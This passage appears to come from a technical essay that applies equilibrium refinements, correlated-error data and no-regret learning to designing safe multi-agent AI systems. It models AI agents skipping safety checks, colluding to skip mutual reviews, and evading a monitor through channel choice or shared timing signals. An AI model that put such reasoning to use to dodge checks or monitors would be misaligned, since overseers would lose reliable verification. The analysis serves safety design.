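A safe equilibrium can be disrupted even when no agent changes its strategy. An agent may intend to check the shared result but misread a file or lose its connection, so the check never happens. In *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games*, Selten (1975) devised a test for equilibria among players that make such mistakes.

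Suppose every player has a small positive probability of playing each action it didn't intend. A Nash equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if it is the limit of equilibria of games with these mistakes as the probabilities shrink to zero. This only has to hold for one sequence of mistake probabilities, so the equilibrium doesn't have to survive every possible pattern of mistakes.

### Mistakes in the fine game

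Suppose both agents in the fine game intend to be Safe, but each skips the check by mistake with probability e. Each agent then faces the same odds as in a population with a safe share of 1 − e, so Safe earns f − e more than Unsafe. With no fine, Unsafe earns e more for any e above zero, so all-Safe is not trembling-hand perfect. With a positive fine, Safe remains the best reply as long as e is below f. As e shrinks to zero, it eventually falls below any positive fine, so even a fine of 0.001 makes all-Safe trembling-hand perfect.

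All-Unsafe also passes whenever the fine is below 1, because a small chance that its partner checks by mistake gives an agent no reason to start checking. The mixed equilibrium passes too, since its players already use both actions with positive probability. So for fines between 0 and 1, trembling-hand perfection rules out none of the three equilibria, whereas the ESS test rules out the mixed one.

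In a two-player game, an equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect exactly when neither player uses a weakly dominated strategy. A strategy is weakly dominated if some other strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. With no fine, Unsafe weakly dominates Safe.

### Error rates that don't vanish

Real agents make mistakes at some fixed rate, and the fine has to exceed that rate. If agents that intend to check fail to do so 5% of the time, a fine of 0.01 passes Selten's test but leaves Unsafe with an advantage of 0.04.

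Mistakes also shrink the basin of attraction of all-Safe. If a share p of agents intend to be Safe and each fails with probability e, only p(1 − e) of the population actually checks. Safe is then the better intention when

p > (1 − f)/(1 − e).

The table shows the effect at a fine of 0.3, assuming that Unsafe agents never check by accident.

| Error rate | Share that must intend to be Safe | Largest share that can defect before Safe stops paying |
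|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 30% |
| 5% | 74% | 26% |
| 10% | 78% | 22% |
| 20% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| 30% | 100% | none |

Inspectors also make mistakes. If they catch a share d of skipped checks and wrongly fine a share m of completed ones, the advantage of Safe falls from f − e to (d − m)f − e. With d at 80%, m at 10% and an error rate of 10%, the fine must exceed about 0.14 instead of 0.1.

Error rates of this size are realistic on difficult tasks. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, had language models infer hidden facts about their teammates, such as which convention a teammate follows in the card game Hanabi. GPT-5.4-mini misread 32% of the teammates it had evidence about, and Claude Opus 5.5 misread 11%. Misreading a teammate differs from skipping a check, so designers would have to measure the error rate for their own task.

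### Stronger tests based on mistakes

At a fine of exactly 1, an agent with an Unsafe partner gets 0 whether it checks (Safe) or skips the check (Unsafe). If partners sometimes check by mistake, Safe becomes the better choice, so all-Unsafe is not trembling-hand perfect. Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium, from 1978, adds the condition that if one mistake would lower a player's payoff more than another, the player must make it far less often.

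Suppose agents can also send malicious files, the faulty action from the discussion of random mutations. A partner loses 120 if it opens the files to check them and 60 if it doesn't. If partners send such files by mistake at least a sixtieth as often as they check by mistake, skipping is no worse than checking, and all-Unsafe passes Selten's test again. It still isn't proper, because Myerson's condition requires mistakes that hurt the agent making them more to be much rarer. Sending the files greatly lowers the sender's payoff and checking doesn't lower it at all, so the files would have to be much rarer than a sixtieth of the checks. But a corrupted update doesn't become less likely because its consequences are worse, so AI agents may not satisfy this condition.

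According to lecture notes by Jörgen Weibull (2012), every ESS is a proper equilibrium and therefore trembling-hand perfect. According to the same notes, any state that is asymptotically stable under the replicator dynamics is also trembling-hand perfect. A designer who has established either property in a symmetric two-player game therefore doesn't need to check separately for trembling-hand perfection. A trembling-hand perfect equilibrium need not have either property, as the mixed equilibrium of the fine game shows.

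Kohlberg and Mertens (1986), in *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria*, went further and asked which equilibria are self-enforcing, concluding that the answer has to be a set of equilibria. Roughly, a set is strategically stable if, for every sufficiently small pattern of mistakes, the game still has an equilibrium close to the set, and no smaller set has this property. Van Damme (1991) explains in *Refinements of Nash Equilibrium* that a norm can be self-enforcing without specifying exactly what players would do in situations that never arise while everyone follows it.

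A strict equilibrium is strategically stable on its own. For larger sets of equilibria, Demichelis and Ritzberger, in *From evolutionary to strategic stability*, prove that a connected set contains a strategically stable set if it attracts nearby populations under at least one of a broad class of evolutionary rules and its Euler characteristic, a number describing its shape, is not zero. Swinkels (1992), in *Evolution and Strategic Stability*, had earlier found a different evolutionarily motivated condition that also guarantees a set contains a strategically stable one.

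### Threats that nobody would carry out

Mistakes matter more when agents move in sequence, because they can lead to situations the equilibrium was supposed to prevent. For example, an agent working for an operator can either check its work or skip the check. If the operator sees that the agent skipped the check, it can tolerate this or shut the agent down.

| | Agent's payoff | Operator's payoff |
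|---|---|---|
| Agent checks | 1 | 3 |
| Agent skips, operator tolerates it | 2 | 1 |
| Agent skips, operator shuts it down | 0 | 0 |

If the operator plans to shut down any agent that skips, the agent prefers to check, since 1 is more than 0. The operator has no reason to change its plan, because it never has to carry it out. Safe behaviour is therefore a Nash equilibrium.

But if the agent skips, the operator loses 1 by shutting it down. When the agent skips by mistake with probability e, planning to shut it down earns the operator e less on average than planning to tolerate the skip. The equilibrium therefore fails Selten's test. In the only equilibrium that passes, the agent skips and the operator tolerates it.

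Selten had proposed a simpler requirement in 1965. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if the players' strategies also form an equilibrium in every part of the game that can stand as a game by itself. This rules out the operator's threat. But if the agent can skip in two ways and the operator can't tell which one it used, the operator's decision no longer begins a self-contained game. Van Damme uses an example of this kind to show that a subgame perfect equilibrium can still contain an empty threat. Trembling-hand perfection excludes that threat too. Selten also proved that every finite game has a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, as long as players never forget what they knew or did.

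The designer can fix this by making the threat worth carrying out, for example by fining operators more than 1 if they tolerate skipped checks. An automatic shutdown that the operator can't cancel would also work.

Critics object to what these tests assume about play after a mistake. As van Damme reports, players must expect everyone to act rationally from then on, even when someone has just failed to. This makes sense for a momentary slip, but a skipped check may also mean that an update has broken the agent and it will keep skipping. Suppose that keeping a broken agent lowers the operator's payoff by a further 2, and that a fraction q of skipped checks come from broken agents. Tolerating a skipped check then gives the operator 1 − 2q on average, so it prefers to shut the agent down when q is above one half. Persistent faults can therefore make a shutdown threat credible when it would be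 empty if every mistake were a one-off.

### One mistake between reciprocators

In a repeated game, punishment can cause problems even when agents do carry it out. Suppose two agents play tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the earlier payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 4 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator when only one defects. If one agent defects by mistake, its partner defects in the next round, while the first agent cooperates because its partner cooperated in the previous round. They keep taking turns defecting, and each averages 2 per round instead of 3.

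Only another mistake can end this pattern. Cooperation resumes if the agent due to defect cooperates, but mutual defection follows if the agent due to cooperate defects. If both mistakes are equally likely and rare, and the game lasts long enough, the pair spends a quarter of its time in mutual cooperation, a quarter in mutual defection and half in alternation. The average payoff is then 2, the same as if both agents chose their moves by tossing coins. Reducing the error rate postpones the first breakdown but doesn't change this long-run average.

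Forgiving strategies avoid the problem. Generous tit-for-tat leaves a fraction of defections unpunished. Another approach is win-stay, lose-shift, which Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied in 1993. An agent repeats its last action after earning 3 or 4 and switches after earning 0 or 1. Suppose one agent defects by mistake and earns 4. It defects again, while its partner, which earned 0, switches to defection. Both now earn 1, so both switch back to cooperation two rounds after the mistake.

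With these payoffs, deliberately defecting once gains 1 immediately but loses 2 in the next round. Win-stay, lose-shift is therefore the best response to itself after every history if the chance of another round is above one half, which is the condition for a strategy to be an ESS when mistakes are always possible. However, it tries to cooperate every second round with a partner that always defects, so it averages only 0.5 per round while the partner averages 2.5.

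### Are these tests redundant?

Du prefers learnable equilibrium to refinements such as perfect, proper and stable equilibrium because these "have no bite in generic normal-form games". A normal-form game is one described by a payoff table, and "generic" means that the payoffs contain no coincidental ties. In the fine game, for example, Selten's test rules out all-Safe only when the fine is exactly 0. With any positive fine, all-Safe is a strict equilibrium, and with any subsidy for skipping, however small, it isn't an equilibrium.

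The objection is much weaker for games played in sequence. When the agent checks, the operator gets 3 whether it planned to shut the agent down or not. Changing the 3 to 3.01 doesn't break this tie, because both plans lead to the same outcome. The game's payoff table contains the tie whatever the numbers are, so the game is never generic in Du's sense.

Rules that people design also create ties, because they often treat many different actions alike. In a second-price auction, suppose an item is worth 10 to one bidder and 6 to another. If the first bids 0 and the second bids 20, the second wins and pays nothing. Neither can gain by changing its bid, since the first would have to pay 20 to win. This Nash equilibrium gives the item to the bidder who values it less. Selten's test rules it out because the second bidder would lose 9 if the first bid 15 by mistake, whereas a bid of 6 could never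 make that bidder lose money.

So these tests add little to a one-round game with a positive fine, where the size of the fine matters far more. They are most useful where safe behaviour depends on a response that agents rarely have to make, such as a shutdown or a refusal to trade.

### When agents make the same mistake

Selten's definition assumes that players make mistakes independently of one another. But agents that run on the same model or read the same faulty document can fail together, which has two opposite effects in the fine game.

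Suppose both agents intend to check and each fails 10% of the time. Nobody checks the result in 1% of cases if their failures are independent, and in 10% of cases if they always fail together. But shared failures strengthen the incentive to be Safe, because an agent's check is wasted when its partner fails alone, and this never happens if the two fail together. The advantage of intending to be Safe is (1 − e)(f − e) when failures are independent and (1 − e)f when they are shared, where e is the error rate and f is the fine. With e = 0.1 and f = 0.05, all-Safe is an equilibrium only when failures are shared, so a designer who tested only the incentives would prefer the system in which unchecked results are ten times as common.

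Beaumaster and Schrater prove a general version of this contrast. Shared errors are less harmful than independent ones when a single error causes most of the damage, because they occur together, but more harmful when agents are supposed to back each other up. If two beliefs are each wrong 20% of the time, moving from independent to fully shared errors raises the chance that both are wrong from 4% to 20% and lowers the chance that at least one is wrong from 36% to 20%.

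Experiments measured how often three observers running on the same model all misread the same teammate. The results suggest that, with better models, the extra observers provide less backup than the models' accuracy implies.

| | One observer is wrong | All three are wrong | All three, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32% | 16% | 3.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 9% | 0.15% |

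The stronger model makes about a third as many errors, but when one copy is wrong, the other two usually are as well, so using three copies is little better than using one.

Using different models helps less than one might expect, because models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected from random choice. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models from different companies. Shared errors can weaken agents' checks on each other's work. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers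 that it would also have given.

Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and reports an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, versus 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers can therefore overstate a system's diversity.

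Even the correlation between each pair of models doesn't determine how often all of them fail. Suppose three agents each fail half the time and every pair fails independently. All three fail together a quarter of the time if the number of failures is always odd, but never if it is always even. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that this ambiguity is general and measures joint failure directly. On a set of 330 mathematics problems, all 67 models from 21 providers failed on 5.2%, more than twice the rate predicted from their pairwise correlations. The exact figure is uncertain because that is only 17 problems, and errors in the answer key would produce the same pattern.

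Most of this evidence comes from questions with known answers. Models can fail together on hard questions without sharing a flaw. Results from deployed groups of agents are scarcer, but *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) cites a study of a three-agent triage system in which joint errors were 3.53 times as common as they would be if the agents erred independently.

Shared causes of failure also limit how much voting can improve reliability. If three agents each fail 10% of the time, independently, a majority fails 2.8% of the time. If 30% of each agent's failures come from a cause that affects all three, the figure rises to about 4.4%, and adding more agents cannot bring it below 3%. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) identifies a second limit: the component that counts the votes can also fail.

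### Coalitions and faulty agents

Agents may also deviate together on purpose. Suppose two agents review each other's work, and checking lowers an agent's payoff by 1. An agent that catches its partner skipping a check gets a reward of 2, and the partner loses 3.

| | Partner checks | Partner skips |
|---|---|---|
| Check | −1 | 1 |
| Skip | −3 | 0 |

Each agent does better by checking, whatever its partner does, so mutual checking is the only equilibrium, and it is strict. But both agents would gain if they agreed to skip checking.

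Whether this matters depends on how binding such an agreement is. In 1987, Douglas Bernheim, Bezalel Peleg and Michael Whinston defined a coalition-proof equilibrium as one where no group can gain by deviating in a way its members would then stick to. Mutual checking is coalition-proof because either agent could gain by reporting the other. In the fine game with a fine between 0 and 1, all-Safe is also coalition-proof, but all-Unsafe is not, because the two agents can switch to Safe together and neither will then want to switch back.

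Coalition-proofness assumes that conspirators will betray one another, which may be a poor assumption for copies of one model that reason alike, or for agents that can commit to a plan by publishing code. *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern, 2006) uses a stricter requirement. An equilibrium is k-resilient if no member of a group of up to k agents can gain when the group deviates together, whether or not the deviation would last. Mutual checking between the two reviewers is 1-resilient but not 2-resilient.

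They combine this with protection against faults. An equilibrium is t-immune if up to t agents can do anything, including act maliciously, without making any of the others worse off. It is (k,t)-robust if it is t-immune and groups of up to k agents can't gain by deviating, whatever t faulty agents do. A Nash equilibrium is the case where k is 1 and t is 0.

In the fine game, all-Safe is resilient against groups of any size, since no agent can earn more than 2. But it isn't even 1-immune, because a faulty partner that skips reduces a Safe agent's payoff from 2 to 0. Raising the fine doesn't help if the money goes to the designer. If a fine of 2 goes to the partner that did check, a Safe agent gets 2 whatever its partner does, and all-Safe is (k,t)-robust for every k and t. But this payment gives agents a reason to make false accusations, so it requires reliable evidence of who checked. It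 also protects only the agents' payoffs, and people who rely on the result may still receive one that nobody has fully verified.

Some equilibria need a trusted mediator that collects private information from the agents and tells each what to do. Abraham and his co-authors studied when agents can replace the mediator by sending messages to one another, and a follow-up paper in 2008 showed when they cannot. Whether they can depends on the number of agents, n.

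| Number of agents | Can messages replace the mediator? |
|---|---|
| n > 3k + 3t | Yes, even if the agents don't know one another's payoffs |
| 2k + 3t < n ≤ 3k + 3t | Yes, if they know the payoffs and can jointly punish deviators; in general, not otherwise |
| n ≤ 2k + 3t | Not in general, even with known payoffs and a punishment |

To tolerate two colluding agents and one faulty one, a system needs at least ten agents, or eight if a suitable punishment exists. With cryptography, fewer agents are enough if they only need to approximate the mediator. A firm that runs its own reliable central controller can ignore these limits, but they apply to open systems without one.

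The system can tolerate fewer independent faults when agents share a model. With 100 agents and no collusion (k = 1), the first row allows up to 32 faulty agents. If ten models each run ten of the agents and a fault in a model affects every copy, the system can tolerate only three faulty models. If the ten copies of a model might also collude, k rises to 10 and the system can tolerate only two faulty models.

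## What learning guarantees on average: correlated and coarse correlated equilibria

Evolutionary stability, stochastic stability and trembling-hand perfection concern what happens to equilibria after a disturbance. Agents that are still learning may not be at an equilibrium, and simple learning rules can't be relied on to reach a Nash equilibrium in every game. A large family of learning rules does have a weaker guarantee that holds in every game, but it concerns the average of play over time and allows many more outcomes than Nash equilibrium does.

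### Regret and exponential weights

An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned per round by taking the best single action throughout. After n rounds,

regret = (1/n) × (total for the best fixed action − total the agent earned).

The comparison assumes that the other agents would have acted the same way. A no-regret learning rule is one whose regret falls to zero or below as n grows, whatever the other agents do. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) shows that such a rule must randomise, because an opponent who can predict an agent's next action can always make that action the wrong one.

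The exponential weights algorithm is a standard no-regret rule. For each action, it keeps a running total of what that action would have earned so far, including in rounds when the agent did something else. It then picks each action with probability proportional to

(1 + ε)^(total/h),

where ε is the learning rate and h is the largest possible payoff. The table follows one agent in the fine game with a fine of 0.3, a learning rate of 1 and h = 2.

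| Round | Total for Safe | Total for Unsafe | Chance of playing Safe | What the partner then does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% | Unsafe |
| 2 | 0 | 0.7 | 44% | Safe |
| 3 | 2 | 2.4 | 47% | Safe |
| 4 | 4 | 4.1 | 49% | Safe |
| 5 | 6 | 5.8 | 52% | |

Each round the partner plays Unsafe moves the totals 0.7 in favour of Unsafe, and each round it plays Safe moves them 0.3 in favour of Safe. The algorithm therefore favours Safe once the partner has played Safe in more than 70% of rounds, the same threshold as in the population model. Over the first four rounds, the agent earns a total of 5.87 on average. Always playing Safe would have earned 6, so its regret is about 0.03 per round.

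With k actions and n rounds, setting ε to √(ln k / n) keeps expected regret to at most 2h√(ln k / n). In this game, this bound is about 0.11 after 1,000 rounds and 0.01 after 100,000.

Swap regret, a stricter measure, compares what the agent earned with what it would have earned under the best rule for replacing its actions. The rule assigns each action one replacement, possibly the action itself, and applies it every time the agent chose that action. Hartline describes how to turn any no-regret algorithm into one that also eliminates swap regret by running a separate copy for each action.

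### The two kinds of correlated equilibrium

Suppose a mediator draws a combination of actions from a distribution that every agent knows, then privately recommends to each agent its own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no agent can expect to gain by deviating after hearing its recommendation, as long as the others follow theirs. It is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no agent can expect to gain by committing to a fixed action before hearing its recommendation, again as long as the others follow theirs.

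Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the recommendations are independent, so an agent learns nothing about the others' recommendations from its own. Every correlated equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium, because if following the recommendation is best whichever one the agent receives, it is also best on average.

The record of past play can replace the mediator if each agent is told what it did in the same randomly chosen past round. If no agent has regret, none would have gained by committing to a fixed action instead, which is the condition for a coarse correlated equilibrium. If no agent has swap regret, the record is a correlated equilibrium. The time-average of joint play therefore approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria when every agent's regret vanishes, and the set of correlated equilibria when every agent's swap regret vanishes.

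In the fine game the two sets are identical. Committing to Safe changes an agent's behaviour only in the rounds when it would have been Unsafe, so with two actions, an agent that can't gain from any fixed action can't gain from replacing its actions either. An agent follows its recommendations if

- when told Safe: f × P(both Safe) ≥ (1 − f) × P(only this agent Safe);
- when told Unsafe: (1 − f) × P(both Unsafe) ≥ f × P(only this agent Unsafe).

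For fines between 0 and 1, any distribution in which the two agents always match meets both conditions. For example, both could check on odd days and skip on even days, or both could skip every day. If both always skip and the fine is 0.3, each earns 0.7 per round and has no regret, because always checking while the other skipped would have earned 0.

### Why zero-sum games are special

The guarantee is much stronger in a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. If neither player has regret, their average strategies form a Nash equilibrium, as Viossat and Zapechelnyuk (2012) point out in *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play*.

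A two-player zero-sum game has a value v. The first player has a strategy that earns at least v on average whatever the other player does, and the second has one that earns at least −v. If neither player has regret, each must have earned at least that much on average. Their payoffs sum to zero, so they earned exactly v and −v. Neither could have done better against the other's average strategy, so the two average strategies are best responses to each other.

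This argument fails in the fine game, where both agents can do well or badly together. With a fine of 0.3, they have no regret whether both always check or both always skip.

### No regret from strictly dominated actions

Viossat and Zapechelnyuk also show that agents can have no regret while using only strictly dominated actions, which are actions that do worse than some alternative whatever the others do. Boone and Mertikopoulos (2023), in *The Equivalence of Dynamic and Strategic Stability under Regularized Learning in Games*, give a version with these payoffs to the agent choosing the row:

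| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | −1/3 | −1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The numbers could describe two agents that exchange files in one of two formats. Actions A and B use the first format, and C and D use the second. An agent gets 1 if the formats match, and is fined 1/3 if it skips a safety check by choosing B or D. Skipping the check never helps, so A always gives an agent 1/3 more than B, and C always gives it 1/3 more than D.

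If both agents play B in odd rounds and D in even rounds, their formats always match and each earns 2/3 per round. An agent that had always played A, or always played C, would have matched half the time and earned 1/2. Always playing B, or always playing D, would have earned 1/6. Over any even number of rounds, regret is therefore 1/2 − 2/3 = −1/6, even though neither agent ever runs the check.

The fixed alternatives look bad because they avoid the fine but lose coordination. Swap regret allows a different replacement for each action. Replacing B with A and D with C avoids the fine, keeps the formats matched and raises the payoff to 1, so each agent has a swap regret of 1/3. The pattern is a coarse correlated equilibrium but not a correlated equilibrium.

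A heavier fine also removes the problem, but it must exceed 1/2, even though any positive fine makes skipping strictly dominated. If the agents rotated through ten formats instead of two, a fixed format would match only a tenth of the time, and the fine would have to exceed 0.9.

Common algorithms would not behave like this. Under exponential weights, A's total payoff grows by 1/3 more than B's in every round, so with a learning rate of 1, B has less than a thousandth of A's weight after about 40 rounds. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk prove that a broad class of no-regret rules eventually abandons strictly dominated actions. The example therefore shows a weakness in the guarantee, because a designer who knows only that agents have no regret can't rule out this behaviour.

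*Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* constructs no-regret algorithms that converge at the optimal rate while every agent plays a strictly dominated action in every period, so faster learning doesn't rule out such play. The algorithms are designed to produce this result, but each one uses only its own agent's payoffs. *Semicoarse Correlated Equilibria and LP-Based Guarantees for Gradient Dynamics in Normal-Form Games* (2025) proposes a set of equilibria between the correlated and coarse correlated equilibria to describe agents that adjust their strategies in small steps towards higher payoffs. But *Paradoxes* proves that even this set, which is smaller than the coarse correlated one, can include strictly dominated actions.

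### Safe on average, unsafe on the day

Eliminating swap regret doesn't make day-to-day play safe either. Suppose both agents in the fine game check for nine days and skip on the tenth, and repeat this forever. With a fine of 0.3, each earns 1.87 on average. Each would have earned 1.8 by always checking and 1.6 by always skipping, so neither has regret.

Each agent's average shows only that it checks 90% of the time. As with shared mistakes, a monitor must record the agents' actions jointly to detect that both skip their checks on the same days.

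Two agents using exponential weights would not keep up this cycle, because a partner that checks 90% of the time makes Safe increasingly attractive. Agents that respond to a shared signal could keep it up, for instance by skipping whenever the system is busy.

In zero-sum games, simple learning can produce persistent swings. Suppose an agent tries to slip a forbidden file through one of two channels, and a monitor can watch only one at a time. This game is Matching Pennies, and at equilibrium both sides split their choices evenly. Under the replicator equation, if the agent starts by using the first channel 90% of the time and the monitor starts by watching it 50% of the time, both will swing between 10% and 90% forever. Their long-run averages are 50%, but on some days the monitor watches the wrong channel most of the time.

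Lechon-Alonso and colleagues note that whether a time-average is good enough depends on its use. A developer who trains agents in a simulation can average their strategies afterwards and deploy the result, but in a live system, people are exposed to what the agents are doing at the time.

Play need not even follow a regular cycle. *Paradoxes* gives a game with six agents and two actions each in which the replicator dynamics are chaotic. Swap regret still vanishes at the optimal rate, and each agent's average strategy converges to a Nash equilibrium. The chaos requires perfectly symmetric starting points, but in simulations, small asymmetries pushed the agents into other cycles rather than to an equilibrium.

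### The case for correlated equilibrium

Despite these problems, correlated equilibrium has a strong claim to be the natural target for learning agents, because simple learning rules reach it. *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2000) introduced one such rule, called regret matching. Suppose an agent in the fine game has just skipped a check. It looks back at every round in which it skipped and calculates how much its average payoff would have risen if it had checked in those rounds instead. In the next round, it checks with probability proportional to that gain and otherwise skips again.

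Suppose the fine is 0.3 and the agent has skipped in 20 of 100 rounds, and its partner checked in 18 of those 20. Checking instead would have gained the agent 18 × 0.3 and lost it 2 × 0.7, a net gain of 4, or 0.04 per round over all 100 rounds. The agent's chance of switching is proportional to 0.04.

Hart and Mas-Colell proved that if all agents follow this rule, the record of joint play converges to the set of correlated equilibria with probability 1. The rule uses only an agent's own payoffs and the history of play. It must also give each agent some chance of repeating its last action, because otherwise two agents that start mismatched in a coordination game could both switch every round and never coordinate.

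They also argue that, outside well-controlled environments, it is hard to rule out signals that let players coordinate. This seems especially relevant to AI agents, which may read the same documents or respond to the same system clock. Nash equilibrium requires players to choose independently, which would be a strange assumption for such agents.

Another argument comes from *Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium* (Brandl, 2026), which proves that correlated equilibrium is the only solution concept that meets a short list of conditions. One is that it never recommends an action that another single action strictly dominates. Coarse correlated equilibrium fails this condition, as the file-format game shows. A second is that adding an exact duplicate of an action makes no real difference. A third is that a recommendation suitable for each of two games is also suitable when players are unsure which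 of the two they are playing. The other conditions are technical.

Eliminating swap regret also protects an agent from manipulation. Hartline gives a game in which an opponent that commits to one strategy, even a random one, can earn at most 0 per round. But the opponent can average about 1 against exponential weights if it plays one action for the first half of the rounds and another for the second half, because the learner's total payoffs for each action still reflect the first half. An agent with no swap regret can't be exploited this way in the long run.

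But convergence to a set doesn't determine where in the set play will go. *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium* (Foster and Vohra, 1997) studies agents that forecast one another's actions and best respond to their forecasts. The forecasts are calibrated: in the rounds where an agent predicts a 70% chance of Safe, its partner plays Safe about 70% of the time. Play then approaches the set of correlated equilibria. In almost every game, each correlated equilibrium is also the limit of play under some calibrated forecasting rule.

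A designer therefore can't dismiss an unsafe correlated equilibrium as one that no calibrated learner would reach. The risk may be smaller than the result suggests, because the proof tailors the forecasts to each equilibrium, and ordinary learning rules may never reach most of these equilibria.

### Making every equilibrium safe

These guarantees alone are enough to make a design safe only if every correlated equilibrium is safe. If the agents eliminate only ordinary regret, every coarse correlated equilibrium must be safe too. This requirement is far stricter than making safe behaviour an equilibrium, but easier to check than evolutionary stability. Both sets of equilibria are defined by linear inequalities, so when the payoff table is small enough to write out, a linear program can find the equilibrium with the highest probability of an unsafe outcome.

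In the fine game with a fine below 1, that probability is 100%, because all-Unsafe is an equilibrium. With a fine above 1, a player told to play Unsafe would gain by switching to Safe, so the mediator never recommends Unsafe in a correlated equilibrium. All-Safe is then the only correlated equilibrium. It is also the only coarse correlated equilibrium.

The guarantee about averages now covers day-to-day play too, because an average can approach all-Safe only if unsafe rounds become rare. Each skipped check costs an agent at least f − 1, so the share of rounds in which it skips is at most

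regret / (f − 1).

With a fine of 1.2, the regret bound for exponential weights allows up to 18% of checks to be missing over 10,000 rounds, and up to 1.8% over a million. A fine of 2 lowers the 10,000-round limit to 5%. A fine just above 1 is therefore enough in theory, but there may be many unsafe rounds before the agents learn.

In larger systems, it may be possible to limit the total harm in every equilibrium without making each one fully safe. Take a congestion game, in which agents choose routes and the cost of each route rises with its traffic. Write C for the average total cost when no agent has regret, and C* for the lowest possible total. No agent would have done better by always taking its route from the best plan. When costs rise in a straight line and none of the coefficients are negative, the total cost of such individual switches is at most (5/3)C* + (1/3)C. So

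C ≤ (5/3)C* + (1/3)C, which gives C ≤ (5/2)C*.

This bound covers every coarse correlated equilibrium, so a designer who could express harm as a cost of this kind would have a bound on average harm. But it doesn't restrict individual actions. *Paradoxes* shows that congestion games within this bound can still have coarse correlated equilibria in which every agent always plays a strictly dominated action. The bound also disappears if the cost formulas may include negative constants, even when the costs themselves stay positive.

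Requiring every correlated equilibrium to be safe is sufficient, but it may be stricter than necessary when the designer knows how the agents learn. With a fine of 0.3, agents that start mostly safe can settle at all-Safe even though unsafe equilibria exist. Boone and Mertikopoulos report that, under a broad class of no-regret rules, a single state is stable and attracts day-to-day play only if it is a strict Nash equilibrium.

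## Which equilibria attract day-to-day play

Low regret limits how badly agents do on average, but it does not determine what they do on a given day. Whether day-to-day play settles at an equilibrium depends largely on whether that equilibrium is strict or mixed. Some safety arrangements, such as random inspection, have only a mixed equilibrium.

### An inspection game

An agent can check its work or skip the check, and an inspector can inspect the work or leave it alone. Checking lowers the agent's payoff by 1. Skipping doesn't change the agent's payoff unless the inspector catches it, which lowers the payoff by 4. Inspecting lowers the inspector's payoff by 1, and missing a skipped check lowers it by 5. The table lists the agent's payoff first.

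| | Inspect | Don't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Check | −1, −1 | −1, 0 |
| Skip | −4, −1 | 0, −5 |

No pair of fixed actions is an equilibrium. If the agent always checks, the inspector stops inspecting. The agent then starts skipping, the inspector resumes inspecting, and the agent goes back to checking. At equilibrium both must randomise, and each must leave the other indifferent between its two actions. If the inspector inspects with probability q, the agent expects −1 from checking and −4q from skipping, which are equal when q = 1/4. If the agent skips with probability r, the inspector expects −1 from inspecting and −5r from not inspecting, which are equal when r = 1/5.

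The skipping rate therefore depends on the inspector's payoffs, not the agent's. Doubling the fine to 8 leaves skipping at 20% and halves inspections to 12.5%. Halving the cost of an inspection cuts skipping to 10%.

These predictions assume that play reaches the equilibrium. Under the replicator equation, with each side learning separately,

dr/dt = r(1 − r)(1 − 4q) and dq/dt = q(1 − q)(5r − 1).

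Skipping rises while the inspection rate is below 25%, and inspections rise while the skipping rate is above 20%. If r is the skipping rate and q is the inspection rate, the product r(1 − r)⁴q(1 − q)³ stays constant, so the two rates follow a closed loop. If the agent starts by skipping half its checks and the inspector starts by inspecting 25% of the time, skipping swings between 4% and 50% forever, and inspections swing between 5% and 59%.

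The long-run averages are still 20% and 25%. The inspector misses a skipped check in 15% of rounds on average, the same as at equilibrium, so the cycle makes no difference to a designer who cares only about the total number of misses. But the misses come in bursts, reaching about 40% of rounds at the worst point. This matters if misses do more harm when they are close together.

Learning in discrete steps makes the swings grow. With exponential weights and steps of 0.1 time units, a small deviation from equilibrium grows by about 27% each cycle.

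### Rules that ignore other agents' payoffs

Changing the learning rule may not help. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call a rule uncoupled if an agent's adjustments depend on its own payoffs and everyone's current strategies, but not on other agents' payoffs. They proved that no uncoupled rule converges to Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium. The theorem covers deterministic rules that respond smoothly to current strategies without using past play, and that are meant to return to equilibrium after any small disturbance. It does not assume that agents try to raise their payoffs.

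One of their proofs uses James Jordan's three-agent game. Suppose each agent chooses one of two servers. Agent 1 earns 1 if agent 2 is on the other server, agent 2 earns 1 if agent 3 is on the other server, and agent 3 earns 1 if agent 1 is. In the only equilibrium, all three choose at random with equal odds.

Suppose agent 1 drifts to using the first server 52% of the time while the others stay at 50%. This new position would be the equilibrium if agent 3's payoff for one kind of mismatch were about 8% higher. A rule that works in that altered game must leave agent 1 where it is. Agent 1 cannot see agent 3's payoffs, so the rule must also leave it there in the original game. Agent 1 therefore does nothing to correct its own drift, and the same argument applies to the other two agents.

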